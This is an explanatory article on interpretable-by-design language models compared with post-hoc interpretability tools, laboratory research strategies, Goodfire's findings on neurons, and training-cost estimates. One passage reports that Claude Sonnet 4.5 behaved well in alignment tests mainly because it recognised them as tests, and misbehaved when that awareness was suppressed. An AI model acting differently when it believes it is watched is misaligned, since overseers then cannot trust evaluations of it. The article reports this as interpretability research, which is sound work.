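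A model that is interpretable by design also faces competition on both tabular data and free text. For tabular data, Rudin's argument applies, and a small transparent formula may be just as accurate. For free text, a bank can use a stronger ordinary model and inspect it with other tools. Banks are already exploring this. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A model that is interpretable by design must give explanations that are enough better than those from such tools to outweigh its lower capability. That seems achievable now for narrow document tasks, where an 8-billion-parameter model is strong enough.

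### What the laboratories are doing

Guide Labs expects the approach to scale, and its business depends on that. The large laboratories have been moving towards methods that work on the models they already have.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. On models that are interpretable by design, it reported some progress but "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models. The post appeared a few weeks after OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers and almost three months before the release of Steerling-8B. The post's conclusion about these techniques is easy to defend for designs with readable connections, but harder to defend for a concept layer at the output, which adds little compute and also explains much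 less.

The team's main example shows why it is content with partial understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's hidden states, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They did not need a vocabulary that covered the rest of the model to do this. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than any from a sparse autoencoder.

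The companion post adds that a method that uses a model's internals during training would need significant success before a developer adopted it, because it requires large changes to standard training software. It would also have to beat the simple alternative of better training data. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* lists auditing and monitoring among the aims of the company's interpretability research and describes sparse autoencoders as a past focus.

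Anthropic's team made a similar change. According to Lindsey, it had mainly been working on a long-term effort to fully understand how neural networks work. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring hidden states for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. An 18-month horizon leaves little time to redesign how the company trains its models.

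Other research could make a redesign seem unnecessary. Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models, argues that ordinary neurons are much more readable than researchers had thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on an essay by Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. One neuron had looked like an arbitrary mixture because it responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, and Cammarata reads it as a detector of pointy things.

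Goodfire has also studied mixtures of experts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that, without any special training, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in the experts raises the loss by only 2.9 percent. Ignoring irreducible loss, that increase is equivalent to needing about 1.6 times the compute.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such findings can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may mean something different in combination than they do alone. GPT-2 XL also dates from 2019, and a neuron with one main meaning may have others. Still, investors and laboratories are interested in interpretability. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million, not the amount in the headline, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In November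 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI and Goodfire had discussed an acquisition or partnership.

No frontier laboratory appears to have announced a large training run for a model that is interpretable by design, and cost alone could explain why. If Nvidia H100 chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour each, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million. A design that needed 1.7 times the compute would add nearly $500 million, and customers who don't ask for explanations would see no benefit.

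Finding out whether the penalty grows would be much cheaper. By the same calculation, training a copy of Steerling-8B without the concept layer would cost around $100,000. Training two models with 100 times Steerling-8B's compute, one with the layer and one without, would cost about $20 million in total and extend the direct comparison from 10²⁰ operations to almost 10²⁵.
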